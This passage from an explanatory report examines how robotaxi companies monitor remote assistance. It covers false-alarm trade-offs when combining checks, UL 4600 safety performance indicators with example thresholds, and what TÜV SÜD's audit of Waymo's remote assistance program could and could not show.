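Waymo (2024) announced that the certification firm TÜV SÜD had independently reviewed its program for emergency crews. Gov1's *Accreditors* reports that the program has involved the San Francisco and Phoenix police, and that Waymo uses officers' feedback to improve its cars. This feedback can correct a design over months, but an officer blocked by a car needs an answer within seconds. The review also did not guarantee that callers would get through, since Waymo's emergency line failed in June 2025, about six months later.

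### Living with false alarms

Each added check produces its own false alarms. If seven checks each raise a false alarm on 1% of trips, and they err independently, about 6.8% of trips will have at least one false alarm.

The rates of missed dangers and false alarms depend heavily on how the company combines the alarms. The table assumes two independent checks that each miss 10% of dangers and raise a false alarm on 5% of safe trips.

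| Rule | Dangers missed | Safe trips with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Respond if either check raises an alarm | 1% | 9.75% |
| Respond only if both do | 19% | 0.25% |

Responding to either alarm alone makes sense when the response causes little disruption, such as slowing down or asking an operator to look at the camera. Waiting for both makes sense when the response is more disruptive, such as suspending service across a city. A company that used one rule for everything would either stop its fleet constantly or miss almost a fifth of the dangers.

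### Safety indicators in UL 4600

These checks are useful only if somebody has decided in advance what counts as a bad result. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, offers a way to do this. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard's third edition, assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision.

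The standard also uses safety performance indicators. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Aaron Kane and a co-author define one as a measurement with a threshold that supports a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company must revise its argument. By this definition, the time operators take to handle a request is an ordinary performance figure unless a safety claim depends on it.

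Some indicators for remote assistance might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The triage layer rarely rates danger as routine | Dangerous cases in random reviews of routine requests | Below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence |
| Cars stop for school buses or ask for help | Illegal passes on bus cameras without a help request | None in 3,000 encounters |
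| Outsiders can reach a person | Calls answered within 30 seconds, including during surges | At least 99% |

None of the seven companies mentioned an indicator for missed requests in its letter to Markey. UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so it would not force a company to choose strict thresholds.

Some violations can be detected only in data from a whole fleet. Kane's example is a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident might be within that budget, or it might be an early sign that the fleet will exceed it. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without an incident to show that it was within the budget. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so it would need about 47 weeks.

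TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, written for Britain's planned regulation of automated vehicles, argues that traffic safety statistics alone are not enough. It recommends combining them with leading indicators, which can show a problem before anyone is hurt. Planted tests that were missed and dangerous cases found in random reviews would both be leading indicators.

### What TÜV SÜD audited at Waymo

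In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance program, and called the audit an industry first (Waymo, 2025). The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site, watching training and daily operations. According to Waymo's letter, they also examined cybersecurity and whether the operators' work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the 2023 guideline from AVSC, an industry consortium. In a separate audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo manages its safety case, including how staff write claims and find evidence for them.

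This is outside scrutiny, and no other company is known to have had its remote assistance audited this way. But the guideline mostly concerns requests that a car does send. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes the guideline's process as collecting data from the vehicle, defining the triggers for a request, and responding. In the same article, Koopman says the safety problem is a car that should have called for help but "is driving confused without realizing it". An auditor can confirm that a company has defined its triggers without learning how often its cars fail to request help when they should.

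Waymo's announcement gives no error rates. The San Francisco power cut came a month later, and in January 2026 an operator wrongly told a car that a school bus was not signalling. Neither event proves the auditors wrong, because a company can follow a guideline on training and procedures and still have too few operators for a blackout. A visit of a few days would also be very unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in several thousand requests.

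The choice of standard also matters. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance, so TÜV SÜD used a standard that the industry had written for itself. Aurora wrote that it led the effort to create the definitions.

AVSC (2026) published a second guideline in August 2026, on how companies train, qualify and assess operators. An audit against it could examine wrong answers more closely, but it would still concern the people who respond to requests. To look for silent failures and misjudged urgency, auditors would have to draw their own random samples of routine requests and of trips with no requests, and plant tests without telling the operators when.
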